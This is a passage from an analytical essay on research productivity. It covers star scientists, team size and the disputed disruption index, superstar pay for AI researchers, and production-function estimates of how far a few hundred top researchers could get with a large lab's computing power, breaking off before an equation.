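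A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the subfields of 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died early with similar subfields that had not lost a star. After a star's death, collaborators published less, but researchers who had never worked with the star published more. These outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while he or she was alive. Even after the death, some of them stayed out of subfields that were hostile to new ideas.

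These deaths are close to a test of how much a field loses when its best people are gone. Their collaborators lose a lot, but other people move into the field, often with different ideas. The stars may still have been important to their fields, since we can't observe what they would have done, and the newcomers' papers may be no substitute for theirs. But the results support the view that a field can replace its leaders better than a laboratory can. They also suggest that a dominant group may slow a field down by discouraging outsiders.

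### Are researchers getting worse on average?

If output depends so much on the person, hiring more researchers may bring in weaker ones and lower the average. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that American spending on research and similar intellectual property had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, after adjusting for the wages of educated workers, while American productivity growth had stayed flat or fallen. Each unit of research effort therefore adds less than a twentieth as much to the growth rate as it did in the 1930s. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

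In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) think research has diminishing returns both because ideas are getting harder to find and because the average ability of researchers has fallen. The share of the American workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most suitable people were already researchers, those who joined later must be less suitable on average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, in which case tripling the share of workers in research would have raised total research ability per member of the workforce by only about half.

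Ekerdt and Wu used earnings to estimate ability. People who left research had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those closest to the borderline between research and other jobs were below average as researchers. People who moved into research had earned more than those who stayed in other jobs. The main cause of the fall in researchers' average ability was the expansion of higher education. The share of graduates who become researchers has declined, but there are many more graduates, and Ekerdt and Wu infer that the additional graduates are less able on average.

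Other evidence fits their account. After Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes in 2002, the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compared American scientists and engineers from two national surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. The later group's scores on a standard aptitude test were lower and more spread out, while other workers' scores did not show the same change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 42 percent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, field and number of co-inventors.

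Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge other possible explanations for the patent figures, such as that new inventors may need longer to reach the frontier of their field now that there is more to learn. Their estimate from earnings assumes that pay reflects research ability, but pay also depends on negotiating skill and on which specialisms are in fashion. The model also assumes that people differ only in ability, but in 1960 American universities and laboratories shut out many able women and Black students. Admitting them should have raised average ability, much as hiring Jewish scientists had helped Rockefeller.

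A fall in the average quality of researchers would help explain why small, selective groups can do unusually well. If the estimate is right, a laboratory that kept the hiring standards of 1960 would have researchers about twice as able as today's average. But adding weaker researchers does not make the existing ones less able, and the best may be as good as ever. A large institution with a low average can still have more excellent researchers than a small one with a high average. Whether it does better than the small one will depend on whether its other researchers help the excellent ones or get in their way.

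### What patents and papers leave out

Patent studies can only count people whose names appear on patents. Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues started with 2.9 million inventors and kept only the 1.25 million who had patents in at least two different years, because their method requires repeated observations. They then needed at least four such years to estimate inventor effects reliably. This mildly selects for success, since it leaves out inventors who tried once and gave up. The sample also excludes managers who never invent anything. Kelly at Bell Labs and Taylor at PARC did most of their best work by choosing people and protecting them from head office, but the results would appear in a patent database under other people's names.

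Patents also do not measure everything a laboratory produces. Companies keep some inventions secret and patent others only to block competitors, and fundamental discoveries may not lead to patents. Papers are a better guide to academic work, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value, and citations depend partly on who wrote the paper. When two researchers make similar contributions, the more famous one usually gets most of the credit. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will be given more.

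The same advantage can make luck look like talent in the studies of movers. Suppose inventor B had one lucky success early on. His employer rewards him with a larger budget and several assistants, and their patents carry his name. When he moves, his new employer has to match the offer. His output stays high at both companies, so the method attributes all of it to him, although much of it came from money that anyone with his reputation would have received. Aliyev and Yoon (2026), in *Harnessing Star Power*, point out that star inventors have high positions and the power to direct their companies' resources, as well as rare expertise. Some of what looks like an inventor's portable skill is probably the work of other people, whom his reputation lets him direct wherever he goes.

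*Unleash the Power of Star Inventors for Innovation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that elite inventors are behind major breakthroughs, but that filling a laboratory with them can hold back its incremental work because they prefer visible projects that raise their status. That would be a drawback for a frontier AI lab, where much of the work is incremental.

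## Do small teams make different discoveries from large ones?

A frontier lab needs both new ideas and a great deal of incremental work, so it has to decide how many people to put on each problem. Extra people bring skills and working hours, but they also have to keep one another informed, which takes more of everyone's time as the group grows.

### Coordination cost and Brooks's law

As at Skunk Works, the number of pairs who may need to talk, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, grows much faster than the group. Ten people make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 300 make 44,850. If each pair needs to talk for five minutes a week, each person spends 45 minutes talking in a group of ten, about four hours in a group of 50 and about 25 hours in a group of 300. With a 40-hour week, a group of 300 would have less total time left for its work than a group of 240.

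Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, warned in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." According to *Brooks's Law* in The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the benefit of dividing work among *N* programmers grows in proportion to *N*, but the effort of coordinating them and merging their work grows in proportion to *N*². Newcomers also need time to learn the project, usually from people who would otherwise be working on it. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". It fits late projects best, because a project with years to run can make up the time spent training people.

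Dividing people into teams avoids most of this coordination. If 300 people work in 30 teams of ten, and only the 30 leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs who need to communicate falls from 44,850 to 1,785, though the leaders then have to pass on whatever other teams need to know. Bell Labs kept other connections open by requiring researchers to help the applied staff. Teams still need some coordination, which is one reason economists apply a parallelisation penalty to research.

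### The disruption index

Team size may affect the kind of discoveries a team makes. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones.

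They measured this with the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had introduced in 2017. The index depends on what later authors cite. If they cite a paper but not the work it built on, the paper has apparently replaced that work. If they cite both, it has added to it. The formula is:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

- nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
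- nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

Suppose 12 later papers cite only the paper, four cite both it and its references, and four cite only the references. Then D is (12 − 4)/20, or 0.4. If four cited only the paper and 12 cited both, D would be −0.4. The index runs from −1, when all the later papers cite both the paper and its references, to 1, when they all cite only the paper.

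Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations show the difference. Per Bak and his colleagues introduced self-organised criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles reach the edge of collapse by themselves, and most later papers that cite theirs do not cite its references. In 1995 Kendall Davis, Wolfgang Ketterle and others turned sodium atoms into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which very cold atoms behave as one. Another group had just done the same with rubidium. Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for the work, but later papers almost always cite the sodium paper together with earlier papers.

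The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that a solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent for disruption. Small teams built on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their results. Large teams built on recent successes and were cited sooner.

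Small teams might attract different people or different problems. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers that the same author wrote in teams of different sizes, and allowed for each paper's subject. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained, so unusual people joining small teams can't be the whole explanation. But the idea may still determine the size of the team, because a scientist might take a strange idea to one colleague and a well-established one to a big collaboration.

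The pattern held in 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, because the database covered only journals. AI researchers also publish mainly at conferences, so the study is weak evidence about AI.

Evans said in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and pay for many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail.

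### Does the index favour small teams?

A paper's score on the index can fall just because its reference list is longer. Suppose the paper in the example above that scored 0.4 had cited 20 more references. Three of the 12 later papers that cited it but none of its original references also cite one of the new ones, so nᵢ falls to nine and nⱼ rises to seven. Another 80 papers cite the new references but not the paper, so nₖ rises from four to 84. D is now (9 − 7)/100, or 0.02, although the discovery is the same.

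Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists lower disruption scores throughout science. The average paper had nine references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Larger teams also tend to write papers with longer reference lists, so they could score lower for that reason alone.

In a second paper, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen and colleagues tested the idea on the journal *PNAS*, which from 2011 published some articles in a longer, online-only format. The longer articles averaged 57 references, against 41 for the others, but were otherwise much alike. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. The team then analysed 7.8 million articles, allowing for references, citations and year. Disruption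 now rose slightly with team size, by only 0.09 standard deviations between two authors and 25. They also explained that the 2019 effect had looked so large because Wu and colleagues ranked papers by percentile. Most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking.

Wu and two colleagues replied in *Team size and its negative impact on the disruption index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They used the same statistical model as Petersen's group and found the same positive relationship between team size and disruption when they counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. With windows of ten years or more, the relationship became negative again, even after allowing for references and citations. The result also reversed when they measured the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over 20 years instead of five. They attribute this to small teams'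 work taking a decade or more to show its full effect. If so, an early review of a small group will tend to undervalue it. The reply addresses the direction of the relationship, but not the objection that the effect is tiny.

Huang and Xie (2026) reopened the dispute in October with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, an analysis of 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size over every time window they tried, from two years to 30, so the length of the window could not explain the result.

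Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better at identifying prize-winning work. Depending on the prize, a winning paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94 to 98 percent of the time on the new index, compared with 26 to 79 percent on the original.

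Within weeks, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index gives every reference the same weight, however minor. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has only 100. Even if all 100 papers that cite the reference also cite the paper, its score against that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. A long list of minor references therefore pushes the average towards 1, whatever the paper contributed. The original index classed 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers as developing earlier work, and the new one classed 106 of them as disruptive. The score of Davis and Ketterle's sodium paper rose from −0.55 to 0.61.

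Both new tests have problems. Huang and Xie deleted references only from papers with several authors, and deletion by itself raises a paper's score, so their procedure probably favours larger teams. They describe it as a diagnostic, not as proof that team size causes disruption. Lin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between papers with the same number of references. They found that teams, especially those of ten or more, were more likely than solo authors to write papers among the 5 percent that most strongly develop earlier work. But this does not show that teams are less likely to write disruptive papers. The evidence that large teams develop existing ideas is therefore fairly good, while the evidence that small teams disrupt is weaker. Any effect of size on the average paper is probably small.

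Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, offer a different explanation. They studied 14 million papers in 19 disciplines and concluded that what they call collaborative synergy accounts for 75 to 85 percent of the relationship between team size and disruption. They did not observe how teams worked. They assumed that scientists tend to choose the team sizes that work best, and inferred the synergy of each size from how common it was in a discipline. Every four-author physics paper therefore gets the same synergy score. Because the score depends only on team size within a discipline, the result can show that the relationship is not a straight line, but not that good collaboration matters more than numbers. They also used a five-year window.

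Their findings about individuals are more useful. Papers with an author in the top 10 percent of their discipline for past disruption were more disruptive than similar papers without one, while papers with an author in the top 10 percent for citations were less disruptive. Both effects were small, about 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1, but they suggest that an employer who wants new ideas shouldn't choose people by citation counts alone.

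### Why teams keep growing

Teams have come to dominate the most heavily cited research, whatever effect their size has on disruption. Between 1955 and 2000 the average science or engineering paper went from 1.9 authors to 3.5. Expensive equipment cannot be the only reason for the growth of teams, because their share of papers rose from 19 percent to 57 percent even in mathematics. In the 1950s the most influential papers in science were more likely to have a single author, but by 2000 a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. Huang and Xie also found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

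The economist Benjamin Jones attributes this growth to what he calls the burden of knowledge. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study longer or specialise more narrowly, but either way they can do less on their own, so they rely more on teams. His data on inventors fit the theory, according to Klein's *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (2009). Age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all increased over time, and the last two were greater in fields with more to learn. Live Science's *Older and Wiser* reports that Jones also found that the age at which people produced notable innovations rose by about six years over the 20th century.

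The burden of knowledge also makes coordination harder. If each person can master a tenth of what a problem requires, solving it takes at least ten people, who form 45 pairs. If the knowledge required then doubles, it takes 20 people, who form 190 pairs. Choosing better people helps only to the extent that they can learn more than others. A small elite group whose members all know the same things would still lack the rest of the knowledge required.

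Jones's theory may help explain why small groups did so well in some historical cases. Electronics was young when Kelly hired Shockley, as was personal computing when Taylor built his laboratory at PARC, so one person could still know much of either field. AI is a young field too, but building a frontier model requires experts in chips, data, training methods and large-scale software, and few people know all of these well.

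Recent evidence supports only part of the theory. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, examined nearly 48,000 articles in six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, team size grew by about 37 percent and papers covered a narrower range of topics, but the established researchers they followed did not clearly become more specialised. Teams may now be growing for other reasons, such as larger grants or looser rules on authorship.

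### Three people or six

A controlled experiment can vary team size directly, unlike a study of citation data. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 114 teams of three or six people problems such as how to reduce plastic waste or keep employees from leaving, and gave the same problems to teams of AI models. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing their source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

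Doubling the team from three to six did not raise the average score, which fell from 0.155 to 0.142 for human teams and from 0.280 to 0.271 for teams of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Neither fall was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that larger teams are worse. But for the price of one team of six, an employer could hire two teams of three, get two ideas of about the same quality, and keep the better one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the effort of coordination may have cancelled out the benefit of extra members. The similar result for AI teams hints that AI agents may have the same problem.

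However, the problems needed no specialist knowledge, so the experiment did not test the main advantage of larger teams in Jones's theory, which is that their members know different things.

### A small team is not a small institution

The citation studies count the authors listed on a paper, not the staff of the institutions where they work. A paper by Bardeen and Brattain counts as the work of two people, however much help they had from the rest of Bell Labs. So even if these studies proved that small teams are more disruptive, they would not show that small institutions are.

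"Small" also means something different in these studies, where a team of ten authors is already large. The 50 to 100 people Zuckerberg wanted would be an enormous team if they all worked on one problem. More realistically, they would be perhaps ten small teams, with fewer managers between them than in a company of thousands.

Small teams often depend on large institutions. Two or three astronomers can make a discovery with a telescope that many other people built and run, and *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) compares access to observing time with the incubators that support start-ups. Most of the creative groups that Heinze and colleagues studied depended on large organisations in a similar way. *Multi-university research teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) found that high-impact science seems to be concentrating in fewer places, even though researchers at different universities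 now work together more often.

Outside funding can also make small teams less likely to disrupt existing ideas. Wu and colleagues looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, and found that small teams with this funding were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas instead of disrupting them. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or teams may feel bound to the plan that won them the grant. A company that sets up a small research team but makes it justify every project to a committee in advance could easily get the same result.

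## How much better are the best AI researchers than the rest?

A company that plans to lead its field with 50 to 100 people is betting that the best researchers are far better than good ones. Pay seems to support that bet. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) reports annual pay ranging from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for the stars of the frontier labs, roughly 600 times as much. The stars also earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who make around $1 million.

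These are rough figures. Epoch AI took the pay of ordinary lab researchers from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own salaries, and the pay of stars from news reports, which tend to cover the largest offers. The reported sums can also cover several years. Meta's reported $250 million offer, for example, comes to $62.5 million a year.

Pay also depends heavily on the employer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives base pay for senior technical staff as $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on advanced models, and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests such models for the British government. It puts pay for senior technical experts at AI companies' European offices at $241,000 to $422,000, and more than $724,000 in some roles, excluding shares. Someone who moved from the EU AI Office to one of these companies could quadruple their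 pay without becoming any better at research.

### The superstar effect

Epoch AI thinks that vastly greater ability is a very incomplete explanation for the high pay of star AI researchers. Silicon Valley does talk about "10x researchers", and some people have a reputation for pulling off "yolo runs", training runs that make many ambitious changes at once based on intuition, where most researchers would have to test each change separately. But Epoch AI argues that large differences in pay would appear even if the stars were only slightly better than everyone else. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect, and it needs two conditions.

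One condition is that a person's work can reach a very large market. A film can entertain any number of viewers at once, but a truck driver delivers one load at a time. In American data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the same ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

The other condition is that quantity can't easily make up for quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, or just over 1 percent, and most people don't know who came second. If a team of slightly slower runners could have replaced him, nobody would have needed to pay a premium for him.

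AI research meets the first condition because a lab serves nearly all its users with a handful of models, so an improvement to one of them can reach hundreds of millions of people. As a hypothetical example, suppose one researcher's work would raise a company's revenue by 1 percent and another's by 1.1 percent. At a start-up with revenue of $10 million, the better researcher is worth an extra $10,000 a year. At a lab with revenue of $30 billion, the same person is worth an extra $30 million. If the weaker researcher earns $1 million, the lab could pay the better one $31 million and be no worse off. A 10 percent difference in ability could therefore produce a 31-fold difference in pay, depending on what rivals offered.

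It is less clear that AI research meets the second condition. Epoch AI argues that it does, because computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. The star is only 50 percent better, but any number of very good researchers would get the same two insights, so the lab can't get the third by hiring more of them.

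This conclusion depends on the very good researchers all seeing the same things. If each instead learned from two of the ten experiments at random, two researchers together would learn from 3.6 on average, more than the star. A third would raise the average to 4.9. Each new researcher would add four-fifths as much as the one before. Similarly, in a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that Epoch AI mentions, the value of extra researchers of the same quality falls exponentially.

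Real researchers are probably somewhere in between. People who trained at the same few labs and read the same papers will often notice the same things. A lab that hired people with different backgrounds would gain more from each hire and might need stars less.

A 100-fold gap in pay therefore need not mean a 100-fold gap in quality, and the superstar effect is not the only reason. A researcher who changes labs knows the results of expensive experiments that the new employer has not run, and hiring the person may cost less than repeating them. This part of the pay is for trade secrets, which lose their value as the field advances. Stars often manage teams too, so their pay may also reflect that work. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Epoch AI uses as its example of a star, has described himself as a manager.

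Labs also believe they are in a race to automate much of human work, which could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner. If the prize were $10 trillion a year, raising the chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion a year. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second sooner, with almost no benefit to society. The labs may also be overrating individual researchers.

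Pay can also understate ability, because some able people, apparently including some inventors, accept less money to work with good colleagues. But most of these causes have the opposite effect, so the pay gap probably exaggerates the gap in ability.

### Asking the researchers

Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality. Existing tests use small, isolated tasks, whereas a frontier lab's projects involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and a lot of coordination. Some forecasters have therefore asked researchers for their own estimates.

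Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the forecasters' own guess of four. Better choice and interpretation of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, leaving a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and everything else.

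The two forecasters later helped build a more detailed model of AI progress for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes as an input the ratio of top to median researchers' research taste, meaning the value of each experiment they choose. It puts a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median, so one experiment this person chooses is worth as much to the lab as 3.7 chosen by a median researcher.

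The survey the project cites on this point had only 12 respondents. It offers some support for the shape of the model's curve, since the gap between the median and the top was about what one would expect from the gap between the 90th percentile and the top. The developers treat the survey very cautiously. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), they acknowledge that data support only some of the model's values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

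The surveys have other problems besides their small samples. Nobody has worked at a company made up entirely of median researchers, so the eight friends were guessing. People with strong views about talent may also be more likely to befriend forecasters who share them. Kokotajlo and Lifland also rely partly on salary differences as evidence that researchers differ greatly, but the superstar effect makes salaries a poor guide. If the respondents had their colleagues' pay in mind, the surveys are not independent of the salary evidence.

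A better test would use actual research, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does. It defines experimental taste as a multiplier on computing power. Someone who needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that takes another person 40 hours has twice the taste. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave each a research problem and 40 hours on one AI chip. An AI agent wrote all the code, so the experts differed only in the experiments they asked for and what they concluded.

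The experts' results varied a lot. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score changed by chance between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Much of what looks like intuition may be habits like this, which other researchers could learn.

The test does not show how far the best researchers are above the median. An average of three people attempted each problem, which is too few to draw conclusions about someone in the top 0.1 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn were also mainly interested in AI systems, the best of which beat the best human attempts by a factor of 2.3, so they used those attempts as a standard and did not estimate the spread among people. They also chose the problems themselves, so the test did not measure how well people decide which problems deserve a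 lab's computing power, which is probably where the best researchers are most valuable.

### What a 3.7-fold gap would mean

Even if the forecasters' figure is right, we can't calculate how much of a lab's research taste belongs to its best few hundred people without knowing how taste varies across everyone else. The AI Futures Project assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. This is a reasonable guess if research needs several skills whose effects multiply. Someone 30 percent better than the median at each of five skills would then be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times as productive.

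The width of the bell curve is its standard deviation, σ. The 99.9th percentile is about three standard deviations above the median, so:

e^(3σ) = 3.7, which gives σ = ln(3.7)/3 ≈ 0.44

Consider a lab with 4,000 researchers. The best 300 are 7.5 percent of them, and on a bell curve the top 7.5 percent starts 1.44 standard deviations above the middle. For a lognormal distribution, the share of the total that belongs to people above a cut-off *z* is Φ(σ − *z*), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The σ appears in the formula because counting each person in proportion to their taste moves the whole curve up by σ standard deviations. The best 300 therefore hold:

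Φ(0.44 − 1.44) = Φ(−1.00) ≈ 16 percent

If a median researcher has one unit of taste, the whole lab has about 4,400 units. The best 300 researchers have about 700 of them, or 2.3 each. The other 3,700 people have about one each, but together they have most of the total because there are more than 12 times as many of them.

If the best 300 held half of the total, σ would be 1.44, and a person three standard deviations above the median would have e^(3 × 1.44), or about 75, times the median's taste. The table shows the same calculation for other ratios.

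| Top researcher's taste, as a multiple of the median | Share held by the best 300 of 4,000 | Origin of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 15% | Survey of eight, choice of experiments only |
| 3.7 | 16% | AI Futures Project's model |
| 6.25 | 20% | Survey of eight, all skills |
| 10 | 25% | The "10x researcher" |
| 75 | 50% | Needed for half |
| 100 | 54% | A 100-fold pay gap, taken as a gap in quality |

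The 6.25 in the table compares two imaginary companies, so it only approximates a gap between two people. Still, the best 300's share changes little across the range the surveys suggest. They would hold a majority only if pay were a nearly exact measure of quality. The lognormal is also far less concentrated than Price's law, under which 63 people would produce half of the work of 4,000. Under the lognormal with σ at 0.44, it would take about 1,300.

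The top of the curve is the least certain part because, with only a dozen respondents, we can't tell whether a few people have far better taste than it predicts. But such people would add little to a simple sum of everyone's taste. One researcher with 100 times the median taste would raise the lab's total by only about 2 percent.

The gap is wider across the whole field than inside a frontier lab, because frontier labs have already turned away most applicants. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a median researcher at a frontier company has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. That would put the best people at roughly 10 to 33 times the world median. But the field also has many more people. If the best of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference are again three standard deviations above the median, the top 300 would hold between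 7 and 14 percent of the total taste.

### When contributions do not add up

The calculation assumes that a lab's research taste is the sum of its members' taste, but the best people also decide what everyone else works on. The AI Futures Project's model averages taste across all researchers, so making 12 median researchers in a lab of 4,000 as good as the top one would raise the average by less than 1 percent. That is surely too small an increase if those 12 people set the directions for the other 3,988. The developers planned to replace the average but did not get to it in time. They think a faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person controls.

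A simple alternative is to model a lab's output as its leader's taste times the work of its staff. Replacing a median leader with one who has 3.7 times the taste would then make the whole lab 3.7 times as productive. The true relationship could be anywhere between adding and multiplying.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates suggest that they lean towards multiplying researchers' contributions rather than adding them. They guess that a real company would speed up by a factor of only about 2.5, the square root of 6.25, if everyone in it became as good as the best. This implies that a real company is already about 2.5 times as fast as one made up of median researchers. If contributions added up, a 6.25-fold gap between the top and the median would make it only about 1.2 times as fast. So on their view the best people already contribute far more than their share of the headcount. The 2.5 is their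 judgement, though, and no survey directly supports it.

Evidence from academic science suggests a smaller effect. When leading scientists died suddenly, their collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8 percent. If those scientists had multiplied their collaborators' work by 3.7, losing them should have cut it by nearly three-quarters. But professors run their own laboratories and choose their own problems. The head of research at an AI lab can cancel a team's experiments or give it ten times the computing power, so losing a good leader may hurt a company much more than it would a group of professors.

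Strong influence over others also makes mistakes more expensive, as happened when Fuchi committed the Fifth Generation institute to logic programming.

If the multiplying view is right, it supports the claim that a few people supply the decisive ideas, but not the claim that a small group can do the whole job. The leader's taste is worth so much only because thousands of people act on it. The multiplying view would also make 300 an odd number to focus on, since a lab needs perhaps a dozen people to set its main directions.

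It also doesn't follow that particular leaders are irreplaceable. In a lab of 4,000 with σ at 0.44, about five people would be three or more standard deviations above the median. The best person would have about 4.6 times the median taste, and the tenth best about 3.4 times. A lab that lost its nine best people could therefore still promote someone with about three-quarters of the best person's taste. But it would have to know who that was, and a lab usually learns whether someone has chosen the right direction only after paying for the experiments.

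## How far could a few hundred researchers get with a large lab's computing power?

A small elite group gives up headcount for better people. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how much computing power the group has. Economists handle such questions with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of several inputs. The formulas below describe algorithmic progress at an AI lab. Most of the numbers in them are guesses, so the results are mainly useful for showing which guesses matter.

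### The same computing power, fewer people

Under the parallelisation penalty, *N* researchers supply *N*^λ units of effort, so doubling a lab's staff raises its output by 62 percent at λ = 0.7 and by 32 percent at λ = 0.4.

The values of λ that people use for AI research are assumptions, not measurements. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for a lab that grows from 800 people to 4,000, and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose the much lower second value to avoid exaggerating what the extra staff would add.

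Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a real company would move about 2.5 times as fast if everyone in it were as good as its best person.

Now compare 300 top researchers with an ordinary lab of 4,000 that has the same computing power. The small group's progress, as a fraction of the large lab's, is:

2.5 × (300/4,000)^λ

At λ = 0.4 this comes to about 0.9, so the small group nearly keeps up with a lab 13 times its size. At λ = 0.7 it comes to about 0.4. The small group matches the larger lab only if λ is about 0.35 or lower.

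No lab could find 300 people who all match its best researcher. Only one researcher in 1,000 reaches the 99.9th percentile, the level the AI Futures Project uses for top researchers, so hiring 300 of them would take a pool of 300,000 people of frontier-lab standard. But 2.5 is also about right for people who do exist. If the best are 6.25 times as good as the median, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey suggests, and people's contributions can be added together, the best 300 people in a lab of 4,000 have about 20 percent of its total ability. They make up 7.5 percent of the staff, so they average about 2.7 times the ability of the average employee.

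### Can people replace computing power?

When the two labs have different amounts of computing power, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution (ε) between researchers and computing. It measures how much a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, and the company responds by using 2 percent more computing power per researcher, ε is 2.

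Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, uses household goods to illustrate the extremes of ε, the elasticity of substitution. Butter and margarine are close to perfect substitutes, for which ε is infinite and more of one makes up for less of the other. Left and right shoes are used in fixed proportions, so ε is 0 and ten extra left shoes are useless. If researchers and computing power were like butter and margarine, a lab short of chips could hire more people instead, but if they were like shoes, the new people would have no chips to run experiments on.

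Both pictures have some truth in AI research. A careful researcher can replace a large experiment with a well-designed small one, or see in advance that an experiment isn't worth running. But somebody eventually has to test an idea at close to full size, however good the reasoning behind it.

The middle case is ε = 1, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. Each input then has a fixed exponent. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, favours something close to this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives his formula:

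algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the whole staff works. If everyone worked twice as fast with the same computing power, progress would rise by 46 percent. Greenblatt intends the formula for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and he thinks exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, are somewhat plausible.

Kwa applies the same formula to computing power, which he estimates grows about threefold a year. That growth alone would multiply research input by about 1.6 each year. Two years of growth would multiply it by 2.7, slightly more than a lab would gain by replacing its entire staff with people as good as its best.

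Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 also helps to choose between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7 in the example of 300 researchers against 4,000. Extra people get in one another's way and also have to share the same chips. If 0.7 covers only the crowding, sharing chips reduces the exponent to 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.39, and the small group reaches about 0.9 of the large lab's speed. With a labour exponent of 0.7 it would reach 0.7 of that speed, and with 0.3 it would reach 1.45 times that speed. So the more a lab's progress depends on computing power, the better a small group does against a large one, provided that it has as much of it.

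### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what labs have actually done. Whitfill, at MIT, and Wu, at Yale, wanted to know whether AI systems that improve AI would eventually run short of computing power. Their equation for the improvement in algorithms is:

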